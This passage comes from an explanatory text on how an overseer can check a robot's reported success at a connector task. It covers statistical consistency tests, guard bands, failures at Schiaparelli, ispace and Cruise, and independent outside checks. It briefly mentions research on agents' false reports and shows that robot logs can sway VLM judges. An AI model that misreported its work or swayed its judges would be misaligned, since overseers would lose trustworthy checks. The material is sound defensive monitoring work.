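The square root of S is 0.5 mm, so this prediction error is exactly one standard error and no cause for concern. The filter moves its estimate towards the reading by a fraction of the error called the Kalman gain, K = P/S = 0.36, which gives a new estimate of 9 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 9.18 mm. The variance falls to (1 − K) × P, or about 0.058 mm², so the standard error is now 0.24 mm.

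If the reading had been 7.5 mm, the prediction error would have been −1.5 mm. Squaring it and dividing by S gives 9. When the filter's assumptions are correct, this quantity follows a chi-squared distribution, which comes from squaring normally distributed errors. For one measured quantity, it exceeds 3.84 in 5% of cases and 6.63 in 1%. A value of 9 therefore suggests a fault but doesn't identify it. The plug may have jammed, the sensor may have failed, or the filter may have assumed errors that were too small. Lecture slides from METU, a university in Ankara, also make the test conditional on correct models of motion and measurement.

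A single alarm is weak evidence when the filter tests many readings. At ten readings a second, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate gives a false alarm about every ten seconds. Several large errors in the same direction are stronger evidence. The test can miss a slow drift, because the filter gradually adjusts its estimate toward the bad readings and each prediction error stays small.

Discarding every reading that fails the test is also dangerous. If the estimate is wrong but the filter treats it as precise, correct readings will fail the test. At least one spacecraft has rejected a correct reading for this reason.

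### Testing two estimates against each other

The overseer can use almost the same test to compare the robot's estimate a with the camera's estimate b. If their standard errors are σₐ and σ_b and the errors are independent, the test statistic is:

d² = (a − b)² / (σₐ² + σ_b²)

With standard errors of 3 mm and 4 mm, the combined standard error is √(9 + 16) = 5 mm. A 12 mm difference is 2.4 times that, so d² is 5.76. This exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84 but not the 1% threshold of 6.63. Measurement error alone would produce a difference at least this large about 1.6% of the time. The overseer has good reason to investigate but can't tell from this result which estimate is wrong.

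For positions in two or three dimensions, the same calculation uses vectors and matrices, and the threshold rises because the measurements can differ along more axes. *CalibTrack* (2026), a study of tracking pedestrians with several cameras, uses a threshold of 9.21 for two dimensions at the 1% level.

Stone, Tran and Williams (2009), in *Improvement in Track-to-Track Association from using an Adaptive Threshold*, use this statistic to decide whether two tracking systems have found the same object. They assume that somebody has already removed any constant bias, and they give a correction for errors that the two systems share. In one dimension, if c is the covariance of the errors (a measure of how much they move together), the variance of the difference becomes:

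σₐ² + σ_b² − 2c

If the correlation between the errors in the example is 0.5, then c = 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 mm². The variance falls from 25 to 13 mm², and the combined standard error from 5 to 3.6 mm. The 12 mm difference is now 3.3 standard errors, so it is stronger evidence of a fault. Shared errors push both estimates the same way and cancel when the overseer subtracts one from the other, so measurement error is less likely to explain a large difference. For the same reason, agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence that both are accurate.

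Separate sensors often share errors. Bar-Shalom and Chen (2006) note that independent sensors' estimates of the same object still depend on each other because unpredictable changes in the object's motion affect them all. For example, if the camera's software and the robot both assume that the plug follows the gripper, a slip will cause errors in both. Converting readings with the same imperfect formula also makes their errors dependent, and *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing Ellipsoid (MEE) Problems* (2010) warns that the exact degree of dependence may be impossible to determine.

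The overseer can still put limits on the standard error of the difference without knowing how the two sensors' errors are correlated. If the sensors have standard errors of 3 and 4 mm, it must lie between 1 mm, if the errors always move together, and 7 mm, if they always move in opposite directions. A 12 mm difference is only 1.7 times the upper limit, so it wouldn't be significant at the 5% level. If the overseer knows that the errors don't tend to move in opposite directions, the upper limit falls to 5 mm and the difference remains suspicious.

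No single threshold suits every task. Stone and colleagues simulated 40 objects and compared four fixed thresholds with one that adapted to how densely the objects were packed and how often each system detected them. The adaptive threshold matched objects correctly at least as often as any fixed one. An overseer can likewise require less evidence before investigating a sensor that often fails, and more if a false alarm would stop a production line.

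A small d² also doesn't prove that the estimates refer to the same position. *Track-To-Track Association for Fusion of Dimension-Reduced Estimates* (Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues, 2023) gives the average value of d², which in one dimension is 1 plus the squared true difference divided by the combined variance. With a combined standard error of 5 mm, a true difference of 3 mm raises the average only from 1 to 1.36, so the test will usually miss the difference.

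### Guard bands

Sensors can agree whether or not the plug meets the criterion. To decide whether it does, the overseer has to compare a measurement with the tolerance, and the measurement is uncertain. The international guide JCGM 106 (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, 2012) explains how to make this decision.

The simplest rule accepts any reading within the tolerance. If the tolerance is 2 mm and the camera measures a gap of 1.99 mm, the plug passes, even though a reading that close to the limit leaves an almost 50% chance that the true gap is too large.

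A **guard band** is a safety margin between the tolerance and the largest reading that the overseer will accept. For normally distributed errors and little prior knowledge of the gap, the probability that the plug meets the criterion is:

probability = Φ((tolerance − reading) / u)

Here u is the standard uncertainty of the reading, which plays the same role as the standard error above, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ reaches 95% when the number in brackets is 1.64. With a tolerance of 2 mm and a standard uncertainty of 0.5 mm, the acceptance limit is:

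2 − 1.64 × 0.5 = 1.18 mm

A plug with a reading of 1.18 mm has a 95% chance of meeting the criterion, and a smaller reading gives a higher chance. A reading of 1.9 mm is within the tolerance but gives only a 58% chance, so it doesn't pass.

By the same arithmetic, the overseer needs a reading of at least 2 + 0.82 = 2.82 mm to be 95% sure that the gap is too large. JCGM gives the example of police using a radar gun with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a 100 km/h limit, they should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more.

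If a reading falls between 1.18 and 2.82 mm, the overseer can't conclude at the 95% level that the task succeeded or that it failed. The overseer can measure again with a better instrument or record the result as undecided. If the procedure allows only pass or fail, a wider guard band reduces false successes but increases missed successes. The right balance depends on the consequences of each mistake, and JCGM treats the choice as a business or policy decision.

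### Why a camera with a 4 mm error cannot confirm a 2 mm tolerance

Now use the stereo camera at 1.2 m, with its standard uncertainty of 4 mm. The acceptance limit becomes:

2 − 1.64 × 4 = −4.56 mm

The gap can't be negative, because the plug would then be beyond the end of the socket. Even a reading of exactly zero isn't enough to confirm success. The formula gives a 69% probability of success for that reading, but it counts impossible negative gaps as successes. If the overseer excludes them and assumes that every gap from 0 to 12 mm was equally likely before the measurement, the probability falls to 38%.

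Agreement between the camera and the robot can be weak evidence that a task succeeded. Suppose the plug has slipped in the grip and stopped 3 mm short, while the robot reports a gap of zero with a claimed standard error of 0.5 mm. The combined standard error is √(4² + 0.5²), or just over 4 mm, so the 5% test finds a disagreement only if the two estimates differ by more than 7.9 mm. The estimates will agree about 89% of the time, compared with about 95% for a fully seated plug. Agreement is almost as common for this failure as for a success, so observing it barely changes the odds between them.

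Averaging the two estimates doesn't help either. The usual method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which gives the robot's over 98% of the weight. The combined estimate is therefore nearly the same as the robot's own, which relies on the mistaken assumption that the plug didn't slip.

A useful camera needs a standard uncertainty well below 1.22 mm. At 1.22 mm, the acceptance limit is zero, and random error would push about half of the fully seated plugs above it. At 0.5 mm, the limit rises to 1.18 mm, and about 99% of them would pass. According to the stereo formula, moving the same camera from 1.2 m to about 42 cm from the plug would reduce the uncertainty to 0.5 mm, provided that the camera can focus at that distance and the matching error stays at 0.1 pixel. The matching error may be larger on a shiny metal plug, so the overseer should first test the camera on plugs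 with known gaps.

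## Accidents in which a machine acted on a wrong estimate

A robot that misjudges the depth of a plug usually damages a connector. The same kind of error has destroyed at least two spacecraft, and in San Francisco it led a driverless car to drag an injured woman along the street. In all three cases, the machine had readings that contradicted its estimate. Investigators have reported why the software didn't use those readings and how people elsewhere learned what had happened.

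### Schiaparelli, 2016

Schiaparelli was a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars. Its inertial measurement unit measured rotation and acceleration, and its radar measured distance from the ground. During the descent, the software calculated the lander's tilt by adding up the measured rotation over time, so an error in one rotation measurement carried into every later tilt estimate.

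On 19 October 2016, the Schiaparelli lander's parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound and the lander began to swing. In *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction*, Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues (2018) found that the swinging exceeded the rotation sensor's limit of about 187.5° per second for roughly one second. A sensor beyond its limit is saturated, so it can show that the rate is high but not how high.

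*ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the report of an inquiry chaired by ESA's inspector general, explains how the Schiaparelli lander miscalculated its tilt. While the rotation sensor's saturation flag was on, the software treated the sensor's limit of 187.5° per second as the true rate. It therefore calculated a steady rotation in one direction, although the lander was swinging back and forth. The calculated tilt was wrong by about 165°, as if the lander were almost upside down. Engineers had expected the flag to last only 15 milliseconds, which would have added less than 3°. Nobody had measured its duration when the supplier delivered the unit.

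The swinging soon died down, and the lander descended normally under its parachute. The radar came on 56 seconds after the parachute opened and measured the distance correctly. To convert a distance r along the radar beam into an altitude, the software used the tilt angle α:

altitude = r × cos α

Aboudan and colleagues give one radar distance as 4,764 m. Multiplying it by the cosine of a 165° tilt, −0.97, gives an altitude of about −4,600 m, far below the ground. The true altitude was 4,756 m.

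The software compared the radar data with its other estimates, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that any conflict would come from a radar fault, so the program didn't check the tilt estimate. They had also reasoned that the lander couldn't land without radar, so after a time limit the software began using the radar data anyway and combined its correct distances with the wrong tilt estimate.

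Because the calculated altitude was so low, the lander released its parachute and fired its thrusters. The rule for switching them off depended on the lander's energy, which for each kilogram is:

energy = g × altitude + ½ × speed²

Suppose the software had an altitude of −3,700 m and a speed of 80 m/s. With Martian gravity at about 3.7 m/s², the potential energy is about −13,700 joules per kilogram and the kinetic energy is 3,200, so the total is well below zero. The thrusters stopped after three seconds, at a true altitude of about 3.7 km. The lander fell for another 34 seconds and hit the ground at roughly 150 m/s. During the fall, the software switched to surface mode and started the instruments, falsely registering a successful landing.

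The radar data could have exposed the error. An upside-down lander would not have received echoes from the ground. The radar also had several beams, and differences between the distances they measured indicate tilt. Aboudan and colleagues fitted a flat surface to four of these distances and obtained a tilt of 20° and, ten seconds later, 5°. Tolker-Nielsen's board believed the lander could potentially have used the radar this way and landed safely even after the saturation.

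The first sign of trouble on Earth was the loss of the radio signal about 43 seconds before the planned touchdown, which a broken transmitter could also have caused. The next day, a NASA orbiter photographed a new dark mark, about 15 m by 40 m, near the expected landing site, with the parachute about 1 km away. The photograph established that the lander had crashed, but the explanation came from a small stream of data it had transmitted during the descent. The lander was due to send the full recording after landing. Aboudan and colleagues' reconstruction of the descent ends at the impact site partly because they shifted it by about 1 km to match the photograph. The shift was within their margin of error, but it means the matching position does not independently confirm the reconstruction.

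### ispace and Intuitive Machines, 2023 and 2025

In April 2023, a lander built by the Japanese company ispace approached a landing site inside a lunar crater, which Mehta identifies as Atlas in *Moon Monday #129*. When the lander crossed the rim, the ground below it dropped by about 3 km, and its laser altimeter correctly measured a sudden increase in height.

ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) gives the company's account of what went wrong. The software had a filter that rejected altimeter readings far from its own estimate, to keep the lander stable if the altimeter failed. It classified the jump at the rim as a sensor fault and stopped using the altimeter's data. That left nothing to correct the estimate, so later readings would have looked wrong as well.

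The estimated altitude reached zero while the lander was still about 5 km up. The cliff accounts for about 3 km of that error. The rest may have built up after the software stopped using the altimeter, although ispace gives no breakdown. By then the lander had slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned for touchdown. At that speed, a controlled descent from 5 km would have taken at least 83 minutes. The lander kept descending until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

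The lander's continued descent contradicted the estimate, as did the altimeter, because a lander that has reached the ground stops descending. The filter might have worked on a flatter approach. ispace had changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. The flight appeared normal to the company's staff until the scheduled landing time. They later found the cause in the lander's data, and SpaceNews published a NASA orbiter's image of the crash site.

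ispace's next lander crashed in June 2025, and this time the altimeter was at fault. ispace (2025) found that it had delivered valid measurements too late for the lander to slow down. According to Mehta, in *Moon Monday #228*, the readings were correct only from about 1 km above the surface. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* gives the last known altitude as 193 m and the speed as 42 m/s, which left less than five seconds before impact. ispace ruled out the guidance software, the engines and the power supply, and found no sign that anyone had mounted the altimeter incorrectly. It concluded that the altimeter had probably either deteriorated in flight or performed worse than expected from the start, but it could not tell which.

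There is less public evidence about another 2025 landing. Athena, a lander built by Intuitive Machines, came to rest on its side near the Moon's south pole in March. Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines' CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown* (2025) reports that the chief executive, speaking on an earnings call, listed interference with the laser altimeter among three causes, along with problems related to lighting, terrain and crater recognition.

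The Athena lunar lander's team was concerned about noise in its altimeter during the final approach, according to a speaker quoted in The Space Bucket's *The Athena Lunar Lander Couldn't Measure Its Distance From The Surface*. The lander's crater tracking was working better than expected, and the team hoped the altimeter would improve closer to the ground, but it stayed noisy until touchdown. Crater tracking could show which part of the Moon the lander was over, but its good results were not evidence that the altitude readings were right.

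### The Cruise collision, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the car's behaviour and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the company's dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

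Exponent found that the car detected the impact but got its location wrong. The software used the positions of nearby objects just before the collision to work out where the car had been hit. These positions came from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The pedestrian was so close to the car that the lidar picked up only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified a frontal collision as a side collision.

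A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software registered a side collision, so the car tried to pull over in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from recognising this. After standing still for less than a tenth of a second, the car moved forward about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, with the pedestrian underneath. The decisive error was about her position. Exponent adds that the software's failure to identify her as a person did not affect the decision, because it responded the same way to anything that wasn't a vehicle.

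A camera on the car's left side showed the feet and lower legs of the woman being dragged throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The anti-lock brakes activated when the front wheel ran over her, and a wheel began to slip 3.8 seconds after the impact. Two seconds later, a mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggered a fault mode that stopped the car, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The wheel sensors thus ended the dragging, although the software had not identified the person causing the wheel problem.

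The car had tracked a pedestrian until the Nissan hit her a few feet away, and then lost track of her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that this history should have been enough to keep the car still, or at least to make it wait for approval from remote staff before moving again. Exponent compared the car with a human driver and found that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before continuing, which supports this view.

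### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise's staff learned of the dragging within hours. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, and at 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car's data indicated it had moved with the pedestrian underneath. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had received this information before the company's meetings with officials that day. The staff who briefed the officials planned to play a 45-second video from the car and discuss the dragging only if somebody asked.

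What each audience learned depended heavily on what Cruise provided and whether the video played properly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal regulator, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the state's permits for driverless cars.

| Audience | What Cruise provided | Did it reveal the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters, 2–3 October | A video that ended around the moment of impact | No |
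| NHTSA, morning of 3 October | The full video, over a failing internet connection | Not clearly, and nobody mentioned it |
| NHTSA, afternoon of 3 October | A file of the full video | Yes |
| City police, fire and transport agencies, 3 October | The full video and a discussion | Yes |
| DMV, 3 October | A video whose content is in dispute | The DMV denies it |
| NHTSA, written reports after 1 and 10 days | A description of the collision | No |
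| NHTSA, written report after 30 days | A fuller description | Yes |

Cruise also told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian. The staff who drafted that statement didn't know it was false, but the company kept using it after senior executives learned that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

At the NHTSA meeting, an official asked whether the remote staff and the car's sensors could detect a trapped pedestrian. A Cruise employee answered yes to both. The answer about the car was misleading at best, since Exponent later found that the software had failed to locate the pedestrian while she was underneath.

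NHTSA's rules require written reports to describe events before, during and after a crash. Cruise assigned the reports to a paralegal who didn't know about the dragging when he wrote the first one. He then asked colleagues whether there was any news and misunderstood the reply, so he wrote in the second report that there were no updates.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The DMV said that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video for the DMV, or tried to, but a forensic review could not establish which video the officials saw.

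Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that employees had intended to mislead regulators, but that finding deserves caution. The law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions (Smith, 2024). The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but none of the regulators. The US government later judged the written reports more harshly. In September 2024, NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reporting. Two months later, in an agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

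### What the accidents have in common

For both Schiaparelli and ispace's first lander, the engineers had decided in advance which sensor to suspect if the data conflicted, and in both cases that sensor was right. The software needed further checks to identify the wrong estimate. Tolker-Nielsen's board recommended simple checks, such as rejecting a negative altitude or a drop from 3.7 km to below ground within one second. Always trusting the altimeter would not solve the problem, because the altimeter on ispace's second lander failed.

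Brief faults also had lasting effects. Schiaparelli's rotation sensor was saturated for about a second, but the software still relied on the resulting tilt estimate more than 80 seconds later, when it released the parachute. The software could have marked the estimate as uncertain during the saturation, which would have been grounds for checking it against the radar. Cruise's software similarly chose its response from data recorded just before the impact, and the car kept moving for about seven seconds while new evidence accumulated.

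The people judging the outcome often depended on the organisation under review. NASA's photographs came from neither the landers nor ispace, but they showed only that a lander had crashed, so investigators needed the operator's data to find out why. Exponent likewise relied on information from Cruise and stated that it could not guarantee that the information was accurate or complete. Bystanders in San Francisco provided some outside evidence by posting footage of the car in its final position. A Cruise engineer pointed out that anyone who compared this footage with video from before the impact could work out that the car had moved.

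### Why accident reports can't show how often this happens

Investigators study these cases because something crashed or somebody was hurt. A wrong estimate that causes no harm may never be noticed. According to Tolker-Nielsen's board, for example, Schiaparelli would probably have landed if the saturation flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, and the other weaknesses in its design would probably have remained unknown. That prediction is uncertain because the lander never performed most of its powered descent.

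Accident reports also rarely include the number of successful attempts, whereas experimenters studying agents' false reports can count every attempt. The Cruise case is a partial exception, because Quinn Emanuel describes it as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving by Cruise's cars. If the risk per mile was constant, one injury in five million miles gives a 95% confidence interval from one injury per 200 million miles to one per 0.9 million.

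That range covers only injuries, and wrong estimates may be far more common. Even incidents on public roads can be missing from a company's reports. When NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it listed four incidents. Cruise had reported two of them to the agency, and the other two had appeared only on social media.

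## Choosing a check that does not depend on the robot

NHTSA knew of two of the four pedestrian incidents from social media rather than from Cruise. An overseer in a factory can't count on bystanders to report failures, and has to arrange an outside check beforehand. An **outside check** tests the outcome with sensors or data that the agent neither controls nor reports. To choose one, the overseer needs to know which failures each check can detect and whether it tends to be wrong in the same circumstances as the robot's own estimate.

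### What the common checks detect and miss

The table below applies eight kinds of check to the connector task.

| Check | Can detect | Can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second fixed camera | A gap that the first camera's angle hides | Anything inside the housing | Mounting and calibration |
| Motion capture | The position of a marked plug, often to within 1 mm | Bent contacts, or a marker that has come loose | Several cameras, and a marker on every plug |
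| Scale | A missing part | How the parts fit together | Little, but few tasks suit it |
| Touch or force sensor | Contact, slip and resistance | What caused the resistance | Wear, drift and recalibration |
| Microphone | The click of a latch | Whether the latch holds afterwards | Background noise |
| Electrical test | A broken circuit | A loose contact that still conducts | Access to both ends of the cable |
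| Functional test | Whether the device works now | Damage that causes a fault later | Time, and a device to connect |
| Inspection by a person | Defects that nobody thought to list | Small or hidden defects | Wages and delay |

A scale is almost useless for checking the connector, because the parts weigh the same whether the plug is seated or resting on the rim. It works well for checking pouring or finding out whether the robot left out a screw. Variation in the parts' weight is often a bigger limit than the scale's precision. If a screw weighs 0.8 g and the plastic housings differ from one another by a gram or more, the weight of the finished product won't reveal a missing screw. Weighing each housing before and after the robot works on it removes that variation.

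Sound can reveal events that leave no visible trace. Molex advertises an audible click when its DuraClik connectors mate properly. ZVEI's *TLF0214 Validation of Low Voltage Automotive Connectors*, an industry guideline, lists an audible-click test alongside tests of pull-out strength and watertightness. *RUIBench* excludes six tasks from one comparison because a judge working from the last camera images rejected many successful attempts. One of the six was playing a tune, which a microphone could have recorded.

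An electrical test checks a connector's purpose more directly, but it can still pass a bad connector. Cirris' *Connector Contact Retention* describes metal contacts inserted far enough into their plastic housing to pass a visual inspection and a continuity test, which checks whether current can flow, but not far enough to lock. These contacts can later slide back and cause a broken or intermittent connection. Some car makers design their connectors to address a similar problem. Workshop Manuals' *FJ Cruiser 4WD V6-4.0L (1GR-FE) (2007)* describes a spring that pushes a half-inserted connector apart so that no current can flow. Operation CHARM's *Electrical Connection Check Mechanism* describes a detection pin that meets a pair of diagnosis terminals when the housing lock closes. With either design, a simple electrical test also checks whether the connector is fully inserted.

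The check can be built into the workpiece. *Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions* (2026) describes a contest in which robots had to locate an electronic task board and perform a series of operations typical of work on an industrial electronics cabinet. Circuitry in the board tracked which steps a robot had completed, so the score didn't depend on any team's cameras. Such a board makes sense for a contest or a test bench, but few products have room for one.

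A person can judge qualities that are hard to measure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that a program can compute the distance between objects from their positions, but that cleanliness requires other evidence. A person's expectations can also affect their judgment, so it helps if they don't know which robot or program they are judging. In a model evaluation report in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), the evaluator compared two control programs without knowing which one was running, and had no part in training them or collecting their data. The evaluator also used an image overlay to give both programs the same ten starting layouts.

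### The trade-off between availability and credibility

A sensor only supplies data, and someone or something has to judge from that data whether the task succeeded. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 "verifiers", its term for anything that scores a robot's behaviour, and groups them by who or what supplies the judgment.

**Human verifiers** are people who judge an attempt, compare two attempts or take over when the robot is about to fail. **Rule-based and formal verifiers** apply a criterion written in advance, such as "the gap is less than 2 mm". **Learned and pretrained verifiers** are neural networks that score images or other data. **Model-intrinsic verifiers** use numbers the robot's own software already computes, such as its uncertainty about the next movement.

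The survey compares these four families on two properties. *Availability* covers how much effort a verdict takes, how early in an attempt it arrives and how often the overseer can ask for one. *Credibility* is how much the overseer can learn about the task from a high score. Across the families, credibility falls as availability rises. A person who opens the housing gives a credible verdict, but nobody can do that for ten thousand connectors a day. The robot's own confidence takes almost no effort to obtain at any moment, but it measures how familiar the behaviour is to the robot's software. A failure that resembles a normal insertion may therefore get a high score.

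This pattern comes from a qualitative reading of the literature, and it has exceptions. Wan and colleagues say that simple true-or-false tests of the final state are confined to simulation because they need exact object positions, which a real camera can only estimate. The contest's task board avoids this problem on real hardware by reading a circuit, so its verdicts are credible and easy to obtain for the steps it covers. Human labels are also a less certain standard than their place in the scheme suggests. The survey finds that researchers report a verifier's agreement with human labels far more often than they report the error rate of those labels.

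The four families also don't specify where the data comes from. A human expert who watches the robot's own camera feed has the same blind spots as the robot, so a crude rule applied to an outside sensor may catch a failure that the expert can't see.

### Looking for shared causes of error

Two checks are independent if, for a given state of the connector, an error in one makes an error in the other neither more nor less likely. In symbols:

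P(both wrong | state) = P(first wrong | state) × P(second wrong | state)

The condition is that the two checks should not tend to be wrong together. Two accurate checks will give the same verdict most of the time because they both respond to the same connector, so that agreement is not a sign of dependence.

To find out whether two checks could fail for the same reason, the overseer can list what would make each one go wrong and look for entries on both lists. Two cameras above the same bench share the lighting, and the robot's arm can block both of them. A camera and a scale don't share these problems. Glare can spoil the picture and a draught can disturb the scale, but neither affects both. Both checks might still be wrong if one computer files their readings under the wrong attempt.

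Two programs that read the same video are both limited by its angle, its blur and any missing frames. If the gripper hides the plug throughout, adding more programs gives no more information about the plug. A second program can still catch the first one's mistakes in interpreting what the video does show, as long as it doesn't make the same ones.

Information from the robot can also make an outside judge less independent. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026) describes experiments in which vision-language models judged frames of a robot at work together with a line of log text. The text described the robot as either making progress on the task or losing progress. As the title indicates, the logs influenced the verdicts. An overseer who wants a second opinion should therefore record the judge's verdict before giving it the robot's account.

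Checks that use different sensors can still make the same errors. A camera and a continuity tester share no parts, yet both can pass the loose contacts that Cirris describes, because a contact that stops just short of its lock looks right and conducts. The overseer should therefore compare the checks separately for each important failure. A practical way is to create the failures on purpose, with a plug that stops 3 mm short, a bent contact or a dimmed lamp, and record which checks are wrong in the same trial.

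### Touch sensors compared with wrist cameras

A touch sensor on the finger doesn't need a line of sight, so it can still work when the gripper blocks the cameras. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, measured how much this helps a robot perform tasks. They trained a robot arm by imitation, using the same demonstrations but different sensors for each version of the control program. Every version kept two other cameras, one fixed on the scene and one egocentric. On three contact-heavy tasks, they ran 60 attempts with each combination of sensors.

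| Task | Neither wrist camera nor touch | Wrist camera only | Touch only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve a marker from an opaque bag | 21.7% | 50.0% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Insert a plug into a socket | 15.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 21.7% | 46.7% | 71.7% | 65.0% |

Touch beat the wrist camera by a statistically significant margin for the bag and the whiteboard. For the plug, which is closest to the connector task, the difference of 8 attempts out of 60 was not significant. On the remaining tasks the robot always had its wrist camera, and the researchers tested whether adding touch helped. Success rose from 43.3% to 65.0% for putting a straw through a cup lid, from 50.0% to 63.3% for a block with a tight fit, and from 76.0% to 88.0% for a sponge. It stayed at 60.0% for a rigid block. The researchers used one robot, one type of touch sensor and one training run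 for each combination, so part of any difference may be luck in training.

These figures measure how well a robot acts with each sense, so they bear only indirectly on how well an overseer could judge the result. In the whiteboard task, the robot using touch picked up the eraser in 48 of 60 attempts and finished the job in 43 of those 48. With the wrist camera, it picked up the eraser in 31 attempts and finished in 28. Both versions succeeded about 90% of the time once the robot was holding the eraser, so the whole advantage of touch came from picking it up. These results don't show whether touch data would help an overseer detect a badly wiped board.

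A direct test would give one judge the recorded touch data and another the wrist video from the same attempts, then compare both judges' verdicts with the known outcomes. Readings from touch pads on the robot's fingers would have to be recorded separately to count as an outside check, because the robot normally reports them itself.

### Tests that act on the world

Some outcomes look the same until someone disturbs the object. Huang, Hu and Jayaraman (2022), in *Training Robots to Evaluate Robots*, give the example of a slightly loose bottle cap, which looks the same as a tight one in any photograph. Turning the bottle upside down reveals the difference. They also consider extra instruments, such as a thermal camera that measures the level of a liquid, but object that these take a lot of work and suit only one task.

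Their alternative was to have a robot learn the test. A person supplies physical examples of success, such as a properly locked door, and a partly trained robot supplies the failures. A second control program then practises on both and earns reward for movements that make them look different afterwards. In a simulated door task, the handle had four identical arms, so a picture could not show which of four positions the hidden latch was in, and at most one of those positions locked the door. The program learned to pull on the door, which opened if it was unlocked. After the pull, a simple image classifier could tell whether the door was locked 99% of the time. For a tower of blocks with one heavy block that had to be at the bottom, the program learned to poke the tower, and the classifier was right 85% of the time. On a real robot that tightened a screw-like valve, the program learned to unscrew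 the valve lightly, and the classifier was right 98% of the time.

The researchers then let the robot test its own work and try again after a failure, up to ten times. This raised its success rate from 64% to 96% for the door, from 82% to 99% for the valve and from 85% to 88% for the blocks. The tests used only the observations the robot already had for the task, so a faulty sensor could spoil both the work and the test. An overseer would do better to make the tug with separate equipment.

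People benefit from such tests too. In *Learning to Grasp in Clutter with Interactive Visual Failure Prediction*, Murray, Gupta and Cakmak had 12 people operate a warehouse robot remotely. A participant chose where to grasp an object in a crowded bin. The robot then closed its gripper and made a short lift-and-pull movement without taking the object out, and the participant judged from the images whether the grasp would succeed. The robot completed the pick if the participant expected success; otherwise, it let go and the participant chose another point.

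The researchers used these judgments to train a classifier. On familiar objects, its accuracy was 46% without the probing movement, no better than guessing. It reached 72% with half a second of probing and 94% with two seconds. On objects that were not in the training data, accuracy rose from 41% to 90%. These scores do not measure the participants' own accuracy. The robot released every grasp that a participant rejected, so nobody could find out how many of those grasps would have worked.

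A harsher approach is to try to make the robot fail. Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016), in *Supervision via Competition*, started from the complaint that a force sensor in the gripper counts many unstable grasps as good ones. They trained a second program to choose, from 15 kinds of shake, the one most likely to dislodge the object. The arm shook at 2 Hz with an amplitude of 25 mm. For a smooth back-and-forth motion, the peak acceleration is:

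amplitude × (2π × frequency)² = 0.025 × (2π × 2)² ≈ 3.9 m/s²

Shaking at about 40% of gravitational acceleration dislodged about 500 of the 2,400 objects that the robot had successfully grasped. In a second experiment, the robot's other arm tried to snatch the object away, and succeeded with about 200 of 700. The researchers had cut the gripping force from 35 N to 7 N to favour the snatching arm, so a robot with its normal grip would probably lose fewer. Training against both shaking and snatching raised the success rate on ten unfamiliar objects from 68% to 82%, at full gripping force.

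In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019) replaced the adversarial program with people who pulled at the object in a simulator. They report that a random pull reduced the success rate of a robot trained without an adversary from 50% to 18% with a stick and from 80% to 40% with a round nut, but only from 40% to 36% with a half-nut. An overseer who counted grasps before the pull would have rated the round nut twice as easy as the half-nut, although secure grasps were almost equally common for the two objects.

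The overseer can also move the camera sideways, which gives two views of a stationary scene, like the two lenses of a stereo camera. If the focal length is 600 pixels and the camera moves 50 mm, a ball 1.2 m away shifts by 25 pixels and a hand 1 m away shifts by 30. The hand shifts 5 pixels more, which shows that it is in front of the ball.

The most relevant test for the connector is to switch the device on and send data through the cable. Moving the cable gently during the transfer makes the test stronger, because a loose contact may conduct while still and fail when it moves.

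### When the test changes the result

A tug can pull out a plug that would have stayed in for years. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the success criterion, and the overseer should base the force of the tug on the loads the connector has to withstand in use. A test harsher than the criterion marks some successes as failures.

The usual compromise is a load well below the one that would break a good part. *Development of an Indium Bump Bond Process for Silicon Pixel Detectors* describes chips held on by 4,160 tiny metal joints. A good joint withstands about 2 mN, so a good chip withstands about 8 N, and the makers pull every chip with 1.8 N. This is gentle enough to use on every product, but it can miss large defects. If the joints share the load equally, 900 good ones can hold 1.8 N, so a chip missing more than three-quarters of its joints could pass. The makers rightly treat a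 failed pull as a sign of a serious mistake in assembly.

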